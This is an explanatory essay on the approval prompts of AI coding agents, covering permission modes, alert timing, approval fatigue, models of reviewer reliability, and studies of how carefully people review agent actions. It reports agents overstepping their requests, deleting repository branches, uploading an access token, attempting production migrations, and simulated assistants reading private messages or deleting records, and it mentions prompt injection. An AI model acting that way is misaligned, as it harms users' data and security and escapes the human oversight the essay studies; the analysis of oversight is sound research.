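# Approval fatigue and notification delay: why people switch off the safety prompts of AI agents

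## Approval prompts, blocked agents and two explanations for switching checks off

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software work. Examples include Codex, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, which is made by the AI company Anthropic. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, for example, the model repeatedly reads files, proposes an edit or a command, and uses the result to choose the next step. The commands an agent runs often have the same access to the machine as the developer's own account, so a bad one can delete files, leak a password or alter a live database.

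Most of these products therefore ask a person before taking certain actions. An *approval prompt* halts the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. The *permission policy* is the set of rules that determine which actions run freely, which need approval and which the software refuses. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15.

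Approval prompts are meant to stop harmful actions, some of which agents have already taken. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (a "prompt injection").

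People in the field call this arrangement a "human in the loop" and count the person's approval as a safeguard. Wang and colleagues support it because only a project's owner can supply some of the information needed to judge whether an action is safe. For example, whether it is safe to delete every temporary file depends on how the project is laid out and how its owner works, and the owner's request seldom spells this out.

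That argument shows only that a person could catch the error. For approval to prevent harm, the policy has to trigger a prompt for the dangerous action, and the person has to see the prompt, read enough of it to recognise the danger, and refuse. The share of dangerous actions that approval stops is roughly the share that trigger a prompt multiplied by the share of those prompts that the person refuses. For example, if 90% of dangerous actions trigger a prompt and the person refuses half of those prompts, approval stops 45% of dangerous actions.

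### One blocked command

Suppose a developer has asked for a clean reinstall of a project's libraries and has turned to something else. The agent proposes `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes the folder where those libraries sit. (This is the sample request in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the manual for "hooks", which are scripts that users attach to set points in a session.)

The policy check comes first. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, it applies rules that forbid an action, then the permission mode in force, then the user's saved permissions, always in that order. A request goes to a person only if none of these settles it. Comparing a command with a list of rules takes too little time to notice, but a single setting can determine whether the user has to approve the command. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for this deletion, while the next looser mode, "accept edits",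 lets deletions inside the working folder run without a prompt.

When a developer uses Manual mode, the agent halts and waits for approval. The *notification latency* is the time from the halt until an alert goes out. The *noticing time* is the time from the alert, or from the halt if there is no alert, until the developer becomes aware of the prompt. The developer then has to read the command and decide, which might take a second for something familiar and much longer for a forty-line script. The *resumption cost* is the time and errors involved in getting back into their own task after the interruption.

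The agent is idle from when it stops for approval until the developer answers. The developer is interrupted only on noticing the prompt, but the disruption continues after the agent resumes. A quicker alert therefore shortens the agent's idle time but doesn't reduce the developer's effort of reading the prompt, deciding, or finding their place again in a half-read document.

According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to refactor an authentication module can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, each requiring the user to switch context. They don't give a count from logs for this example, so "dozens" is better read as an informed description than a measurement.

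### When the alert goes out, and whether it arrives

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code running in a terminal (the text window where developers type commands) sends an alert about a permission prompt once the prompt has waited about six seconds without a keystroke. Each keystroke defers the alert. The delay is apparently meant to spare people who are already at the terminal, since Anthropic says users see these alerts only when they appear to be away from it. A separate idle alert fires about 60 seconds after the agent has finished responding, provided the user has not typed since and no background agent is still running. This longer delay does not apply to permission prompts.

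Timing differs in the desktop app and in the extension for the code editor VS Code. There the permission alert fires about six seconds after the request, even if the user is typing, unless the user has already answered. Before version 2.1.233 this event did not fire in either product, which may explain complaints about silent prompts from users of older versions. Users who want no delay can attach their own script to a different event, which fires as soon as Claude Code asks for permission to use a tool.

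The six seconds refer to an event inside the software, however, and the terminal program determines whether anything then appears on screen. According to Anthropic's list of defaults, Ghostty and Kitty show a desktop notification without any setup, while iTerm2 shows one only after the user turns on its alert settings. Apple's Terminal makes no sound and, depending on its settings, at most flashes the window or bounces the icon. Other terminals, including the one built into VS Code, show nothing until the user configures a bell or a hook.

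Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives a desktop alert as its first worked example, so that users don't have to watch the terminal. A configured alert can still fail without the user noticing. On a Mac, the suggested command fails without an error if the helper program it uses lacks permission to send notifications. On Windows, the dialog can open behind the terminal window, and most Linux containers lack the component that displays notifications.

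A developer using one of the silent terminals gets no alert, so the whole delay is the time it takes to notice the prompt. Bike4Mind's *Never Miss a Beat*, a post on a software company's blog, gives an idea of how long that might be. The writer runs five or six copies of Claude Code at once and estimates that a finished task might go unseen for five minutes while a document is open in another window. Requests for permission stall in the same way. The five minutes is one person's guess, and it refers to finished work rather than a blocked command. If it is roughly right for prompts too, removing the six-second wait would save about 2% of the delay, and getting an alert to appear at all could save most of the rest.

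Anthropic has also put a time limit on one class of prompt. In two of the looser modes, a terminal prompt about deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, counts down for two minutes. If nobody answers, the software refuses the command so that an unattended session can continue. An unnoticed prompt of this kind therefore delays the session by at most two minutes.

### How people stop the asking

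The smallest step toward switching checks off is available at the prompt itself. In Vibe Code, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, a user can allow an action once, for the rest of the session, or always, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. Choosing "always" creates an *allow rule*, a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Claude Code can apply such a rule for one session, for one user in one project, for all of a user's projects, or for everyone who shares a settings file along with the code. Choosing "don't ask again" in a busy moment can therefore remove prompts weeks later and, if the rule is shared, for colleagues who never saw the original prompt.

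How much a rule covers matters as much as how long it lasts. A rule that allows `npm test` covers one routine command, which runs a project's tests, but a rule that allows every shell command, or any command beginning with `python`, covers almost everything, since a Python command can run any code. Anthropic reports that many users set up such blanket rules for convenience. Wang and colleagues add that these permissions only widen, because the products they examined have no principled way to narrow them.

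Modes change the baseline for a whole session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sorts them by what the agent may do unasked, and the differences in what remains as a check are larger than the names suggest:

| Mode in Claude Code | What runs without a prompt | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user, for most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the working folder | The user, for most other commands |
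| Auto | Most actions, after automated review | A second model that can block an action |
| Don't ask | Actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance | The software refuses everything else |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Rules the user wrote to forbid or query an action, and a few built-in prompts |

"Don't ask" and bypass both spare the user from prompts, but "don't ask" refuses any action that would have triggered a prompt, while bypass permits it.

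In *bypass mode*, the agent acts without asking for approval. Claude Code offers it only in sessions that start with it enabled, for instance through a launch option with "dangerously skip permissions" in its name. The first time a user starts the mode interactively, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Claude Code stores the acceptance, so later sessions skip the dialog. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments and warns that it offers no protection against prompt injection. By default, the agent still asks before deleting critical folders, but newer versions have a setting that turns off this prompt too. Administrators can block bypass mode for a whole organisation.

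From version 2.1.283, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Sessions still start in manual mode if the user chooses it, if their settings already specified it, or if auto mode is unavailable. Accounts from before this change, including Anthropic's engineering post, describe a product that prompted users for approval by default.

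### Unread approvals and absent prompts

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention to approval prompts as a person answers more of them. When the agent stops for approval, the person gives it without reading the prompt, so a dangerous command would go through along with the harmless ones. Part of this may be *habituation*, a weakening response to a signal that keeps coming without consequence. Switching the prompts off is different, since a user can do it once, in the settings, and the agent then no longer stops for approval.

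In the multiplication above, approving prompts without reading them lowers the share of prompts that people refuse, while switching prompts off lowers the share of actions that trigger one. Someone who approves without reading still sits through every wait and interruption but gets very little benefit, so bypass mode can seem sensible. That is one way the first habit could lead to the second, but either can occur without the other. A developer may read each prompt carefully and still turn the prompts off out of impatience with the waiting, or may approve blindly for a year without ever opening the settings.

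It is also hard to tell careless approval from careful approval after the fact. Anthropic says that users accept 93% of prompts, a rate that could come from inattentive users or from attentive users whose agent mostly proposes reasonable things. An allow rule can also correct the policy, as when a developer thinks it through and concludes that running the tests is always harmless.

### What each explanation predicts

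The *latency explanation* is that people switch checks off mainly because they learn too late that the agent is waiting. They come back expecting finished work and find that the agent stopped at the second step. The *policy explanation* is that people switch checks off mainly because the agent asks too often about harmless things.

Anthropic leans towards the second explanation. It says that repeated clicking wears down users' attention, and that they avoid it either by confining the agent to a sandbox (a walled-off environment where it can do little damage) or by skipping permissions altogether. This account comes from the agent's maker, in a post introducing a feature that reduces prompts, and includes no data on users' reasons. Mistral, introducing its own feature for reducing prompts, likewise says that many prompts concern actions people approve anyway. The Bike4Mind post supports only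 part of the latency explanation. Its writer notices prompts late, but responded by spending ten minutes setting up sounds and visual alerts, and left the checks on.

If the latency explanation is right, making alerts faster and more reliable without changing how often the agent asks should lead fewer people to turn on bypass mode or save blanket rules. The drop should be largest among those who leave the terminal or run several agents at once. People who watch the terminal should hardly change their behavior, since they already notice prompts immediately. If the policy explanation is right, about as many people should switch checks off as before. The number might even rise, because a prompt that used to wait in a background window would now interrupt the user every time.

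In the reverse case, a product cuts its prompts but its alerts stay as slow as before. If fewer people then use bypass mode, either explanation could account for it. The policy explanation predicts this drop, provided the removed prompts are the harmless ones. The latency explanation can predict it too, because fewer prompts mean less total waiting. Thirty prompts at two minutes each hold up an agent for an hour, while ten hold it up for twenty minutes. A better test would keep the total wait fixed by comparing thirty waits of two minutes with ten of six. The policy explanation predicts that fewer people would switch checks off with ten prompts. The latency explanation predicts no improvement, and perhaps a worse result, because people would discover each prompt later.

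The latency explanation predicts little about approvals given without reading the prompt, because a person who reaches the prompt sooner has no new reason to read it. Removing harmless prompts might help, if attention does fall as a person answers more prompts.

Some users fit neither explanation well. A developer who starts a long job and goes to bed will not respond to an alert, however fast it arrives. Because the prompt requires someone to be present, even one justified prompt at two in the morning stops the job until the developer wakes up. If a large share of users in bypass mode work this way, faster notification would persuade few of them to turn prompts back on.

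## Models of the time lost to waiting and the attention spent on reviewing

How much a faster alert can save depends on how the lost time divides between the agent and its user. The agent waits on the prompts that the user misses at first, while the user spends some time on every prompt. Over a working day:

*Agent idle time* = missed prompts × (notification latency + noticing time)

*Handling time* = all prompts × (decision time + resumption cost)

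The agent is also idle while the user reads a prompt, but the model counts those seconds once, as handling.

Suppose an agent raises 40 prompts in a day, the user misses 10 of them at first, and each prompt takes 20 seconds to handle. The user takes 300 seconds to notice a missed prompt without an alert, but only 20 seconds after an alert goes out. The alert is delayed by six seconds, which is Claude Code's default. The other numbers are illustrative.

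| Setup | Agent idle (s) | Handling (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, no alert | 3,000 | 800 | 3,800 |
| 40 prompts, alert after 6 seconds | 260 | 800 | 1,060 |
| 40 prompts, immediate alert | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 8 prompts, no alert | 600 | 160 | 760 |
| 8 prompts, alert after 6 seconds | 52 | 160 | 212 |

Adding an alert with a six-second delay saves 2,740 seconds, and removing the delay saves another 60. Cutting the prompts from 40 to eight, with the six-second alert still in place, saves 848 seconds. Eight prompts with no alert take less time in total than 40 with an immediate alert, because cutting prompts reduces both idle time and handling time.

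### Inputs that change the ranking

If a user with no alert keeps missing a quarter of the prompts, removing half the prompts halves the total. Adding the six-second alert instead saves 72%, which is more than removing half the prompts would save but less than removing four fifths of them.

The proviso about missed prompts matters, though, because a looser policy might mostly remove prompts that the user would have seen at once, such as requests to edit files early in a session. If the eight remaining prompts all arrive while the user is elsewhere, they take 2,560 seconds without an alert, far more than 40 prompts take with one.

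The six-second delay matters most when the user notices and handles prompts quickly. If a user misses all 40 prompts at first, but notices each one two seconds after the alert and handles it in three, an immediate alert would cut the total time lost from 440 seconds to 200. But someone who handles a prompt in three seconds is probably not reading much of it, so these approvals may not prevent much harm.

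Adding the two kinds of time also assumes that a second of the agent's time is worth as much as a second of the user's. A developer who has gone to lunch may hardly care that the agent is idle. If an idle second counts for a tenth of a handling second, adding the six-second alert lowers the weighted total from 1,100 to 826, while cutting the prompts to eight without an alert lowers it to 220. For someone working against a deadline, an idle second could count for more than a handling second. It would have to count for nearly twice as much for the alert to lower the total more than removing four fifths of the prompts.

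Finally, an alert can make a prompt take longer to handle, since it interrupts the user at a moment they did not choose. In this example, the alert would have to add more than 274 seconds to the handling of each missed prompt before the user was better off without it. That seems long for a brief approval, though measurements of how long people take to resume interrupted work are a better guide than intuition.

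### One person, several agents

Someone with several agents can let one wait while attending to another, so the simple sum no longer describes the loss. Researchers who study robots have a measure for this situation, called *fan-out*: the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the person ignores it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time the person has to spend on it before turning away again. One robot takes up a fraction IE / (IE + NT) of the person's attention, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

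FO = (IE + NT) / IE = NT / IE + 1

For a coding agent, neglect time is the time it works between halts, and interaction effort is the time a person spends handling each halt. An agent that works for three minutes between prompts and needs 20 seconds of handling at each one gives a fan-out of 180 / 20 + 1 = 10. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

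This formula assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting (WT), with IT standing for interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle's waiting time has two parts. It may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or it may wait because the operator has not realised that it needs attention. For a halted coding agent, the second part corresponds to the notification latency plus the time the user takes to notice the notification.

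In the earlier example the user missed a quarter of the prompts for 300 seconds each, an average of 75 seconds per prompt. Including this delay in the formula, and ignoring queues, lowers fan-out from 10 to 2.9. A six-second alert raises it to 7.8 and an immediate alert to 8.2. If the agent asks a fifth as often, neglect time rises to 15 minutes and the formula gives 35 agents with the six-second alert. Developers shouldn't expect to run that many, because Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction, and a developer also has to start the tasks and check the finished code.

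In their experiment, twelve people, most with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Waits averaged 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, 35.0 seconds in queues and 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out and sent new instructions. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

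More help did not always reduce the waiting. When one version of the display highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. They also counted a wait as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else, whereas a developer often misses a prompt because of other work. The percentages may therefore not apply to coding agents, even if the mechanism does.

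The revised formula treats waiting as though it used up the operator's time. That is a sensible precaution for an aircraft that may be flying into danger, but a halted coding agent is usually safe where it is. If each agent works for 180 seconds, waits unnoticed for 75 and needs 20 seconds of handling, the user can start more agents to fill the gap and, in principle, keep about nine working on average, the same as with no unnoticed waits. Developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did something like this, running sessions in parallel partly to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting.

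But interaction effort grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide this effort into choosing which robot to help, recovering the context, planning what to do and expressing the instruction. With an approval prompt, expressing the instruction takes a single keystroke, but the other steps may take much longer if the user has six terminals open and can't remember why an agent wanted to delete a folder. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that recovering context sets the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

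They also discuss software that picks out the robot in most need of attention, and the risk that it picks badly. Their example is a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard ends up watching trees in the car park. Alerts for every harmless command similarly draw the user's attention to things that don't need it, and delivering them faster would only distract the user sooner.

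Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the original formula with people directing simulated robots through mazes. They reasoned that, if the formula holds, making the robots smarter without changing the controls should leave interaction effort the same. In the main test, the average number of robots in use rose from 1.46 with the simplest type to 5.11 with robots that could plan around obstacles, while the calculated effort stayed at about 3. The formula was less accurate when people could barely keep one robot going. In a test that varied the robots' speed, calculated effort for one type fell from 3.51 to 2.53 as fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. This fits the idea that each extra robot adds to the effort of supervising the others.

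There is little comparable evidence for coding agents. In a trial with 16 developers, Long and colleagues found that a tool combining planning, logging and a status dashboard raised the average peak number of agents from 2.31 to 3.25. Participants reported no significant gain in their sense of control. These numbers are far below the 7.8 in the example, but the trial may not have reached the limit of anyone's attention. Each project had only six tickets, some of which depended on one another or changed the same file, so no more than four could sensibly start at once. Olsen and Wood use the term *task saturation* for having too little work to occupy a person's full attention.

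Most people don't need fan-out. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's usage data for one week in June 2026, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users of Codex never had two agents working at the same time. The simple waiting-time sum fits these users well enough. Among OpenAI's own staff, however, 28.6% had five or more agents working at once at some point that week.

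At that scale, queues start to matter as well as noticing. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, models requests for human review as a queue. Requests arrive at random, each takes a varying time to answer, and what matters is the share of the reviewer's time that they fill. With a single reviewer the average wait is

handling time × share of time filled / (1 − share of time filled)

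Suppose each agent sends a prompt every three minutes and each prompt takes 20 seconds to review. The average wait in the queue is 10 seconds with three agents, 40 with six and 160 with eight. With nine agents, the prompts fill all of the reviewer's time, and in the model the wait grows without limit. A halted coding agent sends no further prompts, so in practice the queue would stay finite, but more and more agents would stand idle. Faster alerts can't help here because the user already knows that agents are waiting. *SARC* suggests adding reviewers, narrowing the rule about what needs review, or refusing some actions automatically.

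### Reviews that get worse as they add up

In the models so far, each prompt takes time, but the user's judgment stays the same from the first prompt to the last. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, examines what happens if that judgment declines. The model has a *guard*, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets an action run if its score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it (asks a person). Lowering the threshold therefore produces more prompts.

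The person's reliability, *r*, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed, written ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the person's capacity. If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there. A dangerous action can get through if the guard runs it without asking or if the person approves it.

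Danger let through = [dangerous actions run without asking + the sum of (1 − r) over escalated dangerous actions] / all dangerous actions

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, scored by fixed rules and a language model. The set is deliberately hard, with disguised attacks alongside harmless commands that look alarming. Without fatigue, the guard does best by escalating almost everything, because Turan sets the cost of running the worst actions unasked at 50 times that of a needless prompt. With fatigue, the best setting asks less often:

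| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Once a person is past their reviewing capacity, each extra prompt lowers the reliability of every later review by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If 20 dangerous actions are still to come before reliability reaches that minimum, one extra prompt lets through 0.4 more of them on average. Asking about an action is therefore worthwhile only if the prompt has more than a 40% chance of catching a dangerous action.

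Turan states that this result comes from a model and not a study of people, and credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier work. The result depends on the assumption of fatigue, because if reliability never fell, asking about everything would be the safest policy. The capacity, the rate of decline and the floor are assumed values that nobody has fitted to human data. In the model, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes and a tired one never recovers, even overnight. If people do recover, 40 prompts spread over a day might do much less damage than 40 in an hour.

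The judgments about risk are also shaky. One person labelled all 125 actions. When Turan had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human developers may well disagree too, so one might want to keep a prompt that another finds pointless.

Turan's test set differs from ordinary use in another way: about two thirds of its actions are dangerous. In everyday work the share must be far smaller, and most prompts will then be false alarms even if the guard is good. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a system where one model passes doubtful work to another for review, gives the formula for this. If π is the share of items with a real problem, *r* the share of those that the screen catches (not the reviewer's reliability here), and *f* the share of acceptable items that it flags by mistake,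 then

share escalated = πr + (1 − π)f

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the guard flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones. It then escalates about 51 actions in every 1,000, and fewer than 2% of the prompts concern a real danger. With these figures and a capacity of 25, Turan's reliability curve gives a larger difference between reviewing every action and reviewing only escalated ones than the original test set does. A person who reviews all 1,000 actions in one run catches the dangerous one about 24% of the time. If the person reviews only the actions the guard escalates, the chance that both guard and person catch it is about 78%.

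A guard's overall accuracy may not show how much human attention it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

### Why rare dangers get through

Even a fresh, attentive reviewer might miss dangers because they are rare. Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar, explains how.

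In this theory, each prompt gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands look more suspicious than safe ones on average, but the two groups overlap. For example, a harmless command that deletes a library folder can look worse than an inconspicuous one that uploads a password. The reviewer refuses any command that looks more suspicious than a cut-off, called the *criterion*. A separate quantity, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer can tell the two groups apart. It is the distance between their average levels of suspiciousness, in units of their spread.

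Moving the criterion trades one error for another. A strict reviewer refuses more dangerous commands but also more harmless ones, and a lenient reviewer does the reverse. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse when the impression is more typical of a dangerous command than of a harmless one by at least this ratio:

(harmless prompts / dangerous prompts) × (cost of refusing a harmless command / cost of approving a dangerous one)

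If half of all prompts are dangerous and both errors are equally bad, the ratio is 1. If only one prompt in 100 is dangerous, the ratio rises to 99, so the reviewer should approve even fairly suspicious commands, because nearly all of them will be harmless. The table shows the share of dangerous commands that an ideal reviewer refuses, assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The last two rows show the results after removing four fifths of the harmless prompts and keeping all the dangerous ones.

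| Dangerous prompts | Cost of a wrong approval against a wrong refusal | Refused, d′ = 2 | Refused, d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 84% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 10% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 times as high | 74% | 43% |
| 1 in 21 | Equal | 31% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 21 | 50 times as high | 93% | 92% |

When both errors are equally bad, making danger rare cuts the share of dangerous commands refused from 84% to 10%, even though the reviewer can still tell the commands apart equally well. High stakes should move the criterion back, as in the third row, but users may not feel them. A wrong refusal delays the job immediately, because the agent stops or tries something else, while a wrong approval often has no visible effect for days. Users who learn from experience may therefore treat the two errors as about equally bad.

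Skimming is a different problem because a reviewer who reads only the first few words of each command has a lower *d′*. In the third row, a fall in *d′* from 2 to 1 reduces the share refused from 74% to 43%. A clearer description of what the command will do could help a reviewer who skims, but it would help less with one who reads carefully and has come to expect commands to be safe.

A faster alert changes neither the mix of prompts nor *d′*, so under this model it should not make approval more careful. Removing harmless prompts improves the mix, but the benefit depends on which ones are removed. A sensible policy would remove the obviously harmless prompts first, leaving those that are harder to tell from dangerous ones. If *d′* fell from 2 to 1 as a result, the reviewer who treats both kinds of error as equally bad would refuse under 1% of dangerous commands, down from 10% before the cut.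 The reviewer facing high stakes would still refuse 92% of dangerous commands, but would also refuse about two thirds of the remaining harmless ones, which few people would tolerate for long. These figures describe an ideal reviewer, and finding out how close real users come requires measuring their detection rates.

### When a user would switch the prompts off

None of these models includes the choice to switch the prompts off. A rough way to add it is to compare the time prompts take with the time they save by preventing accidents. Suppose an agent proposes one seriously damaging command in 20 working days, and the user catches half of such commands. If each accident would take eight hours to repair, the prompts save 720 seconds a day on average. In the first example, 40 prompts take 1,060 seconds a day with a six-second alert and 1,000 with an immediate one. A user who considered only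 time would switch them off in either case, but would keep them on if there were only eight a day, taking 212 seconds. The policy explanation predicts this pattern.

If repairs take 16 hours, the saving is 1,440 seconds a day, and the same user would keep all 40 prompts with an alert but switch them off without one, as the latency explanation predicts. Whether the alert comes immediately or after six seconds changes the user's decision only if the saving is between 1,000 and 1,060 seconds, which corresponds to repairs of about 11 to 12 hours.

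Few users are likely to do this calculation, and those who tried would have to guess how often the agent goes wrong. A developer who has approved thousands of harmless commands and never seen a dangerous one may think the risk is close to zero, so even eight well-timed prompts a day would seem like a waste of time.

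## Experiments on how carefully people review approval requests

In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action and then gets worse. In tests, real people have started out catching a much smaller share. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one large test, with 1,053 professional testers.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired the testers through a research firm for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

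The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, testers refused six, and the other 110 got past both. A tester who reviewed only those 116 commands would therefore have caught six, assuming the same level of attention.

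Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline accounts for few of the misses. If everyone had kept up the early rate, about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, compared with the 86% that did. On these figures, fewer prompts per session would not have made these testers reliable reviewers.

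The testers may already have had approval fatigue when the study began, though, and this could explain some of the early misses. A professional tester who has approved thousands of prompts at work brings that habit to the first prompt of a session. Anthropic doesn't report how much experience the testers had with coding agents.

The decline from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing the command may have been the ones who approved everything quickly, and they might have missed it at the fifth prompt too. People late in a session may also be bored or keen to finish, which would lower their attention even if they had seen few prompts. These problems don't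 affect the overall rate of 13.6%, which has a margin of error of about two percentage points with 1,053 testers.

Even an ideal reviewer misses many rare dangers that look harmless, so a low refusal rate doesn't by itself prove that people weren't reading. But a clearly dangerous command should stand out to anyone who reads it. With a *d′* of 4, an ideal reviewer who treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad would refuse about 80% of dangerous commands, even if only one prompt in 100 were dangerous. The testers' refusal rate was 13.6%, so most of them probably either didn't read the command or didn't care what it would do.

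The testers may not have cared, since they had no project of their own to lose and refusing a command might have slowed down a job they wanted to finish. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. It's hard to guess which effect was larger, so the rate among developers working on their own code could be higher or lower.

The results also omit the false alarm rate, meaning how often the testers refused harmless prompts. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, refusing 5% of dangerous ones late in a session would be only slightly better than refusing at random. A fair comparison with the classifier also requires false alarm rates, since a program that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands.

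Some caution is warranted because Anthropic makes the product and presented the result as a reason to change its default setting. The post also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. Still, modest flaws in the design would be unlikely to reverse a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%.

### When people write the rules themselves

People who supervise an agent as their main task can do considerably better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed the decisions of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. In sessions of about 11 minutes, they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar entries and an airport trip.

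The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to every participant. Eleven were part of what the participant had asked for, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the request. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run, blocked none and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information. Five actions outside these categories ran without a prompt.

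| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 s |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 s |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20 percentage points less than the people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

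Participants decided very little in advance. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 required the assistant to ask first, 16 prohibited the action and 10 allowed it without asking. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask first" for all four categories. That choice makes sense for spending, because a complete ban would have stopped the airport ride. But 23 of the 35 also chose it for private information, where a ban would have blocked two intrusive actions and no useful ones. They could not have known this when they wrote the rule.

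Most of the overreach therefore reached the users as prompts. The 35 participants faced 245 cases in total, and the "ask first" rules turned 199 of them into prompts, of which participants approved 133. "Never" rules blocked 31 cases, and "go ahead" rules let 15 through. Participants had expressly approved 90% of the 148 cases that ran.

It's less clear why the rule-writers approved so much more than the other groups, who saw prompts for the same seven actions. Selection explains some of the difference, because the most cautious users had already banned some actions and their refusals don't appear among the answers to prompts. But it can't explain all of it. Even if automatic blocks count as refusals and automatic go-aheads as approvals, the rule-writers accepted 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action.

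Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already done the checking, so a prompt that followed their own rule seemed legitimate. Yan didn't collect participants' reasons and leaves the cause open. Some participants changed their minds within minutes. In 56 cases, a participant said before the task that the assistant should never do a particular kind of thing, then wrote an "ask first" rule that covered it. In 24 of those cases, they approved the action when the prompt arrived. Participants in all three groups also reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling seems to be a poor guide to what people allow.

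The group with the most prompts was the strictest, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people review more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Signal detection theory also predicts stricter review when a larger share of the prompts is bad, but the automated-review group was slightly more lenient even though overreach made up 70% of its prompts, compared with 39% when people had to approve everything. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone or to teach people what share of requests is bad. The groups had also read different things about the assistant, so the number of prompts wasn't the only difference between them.

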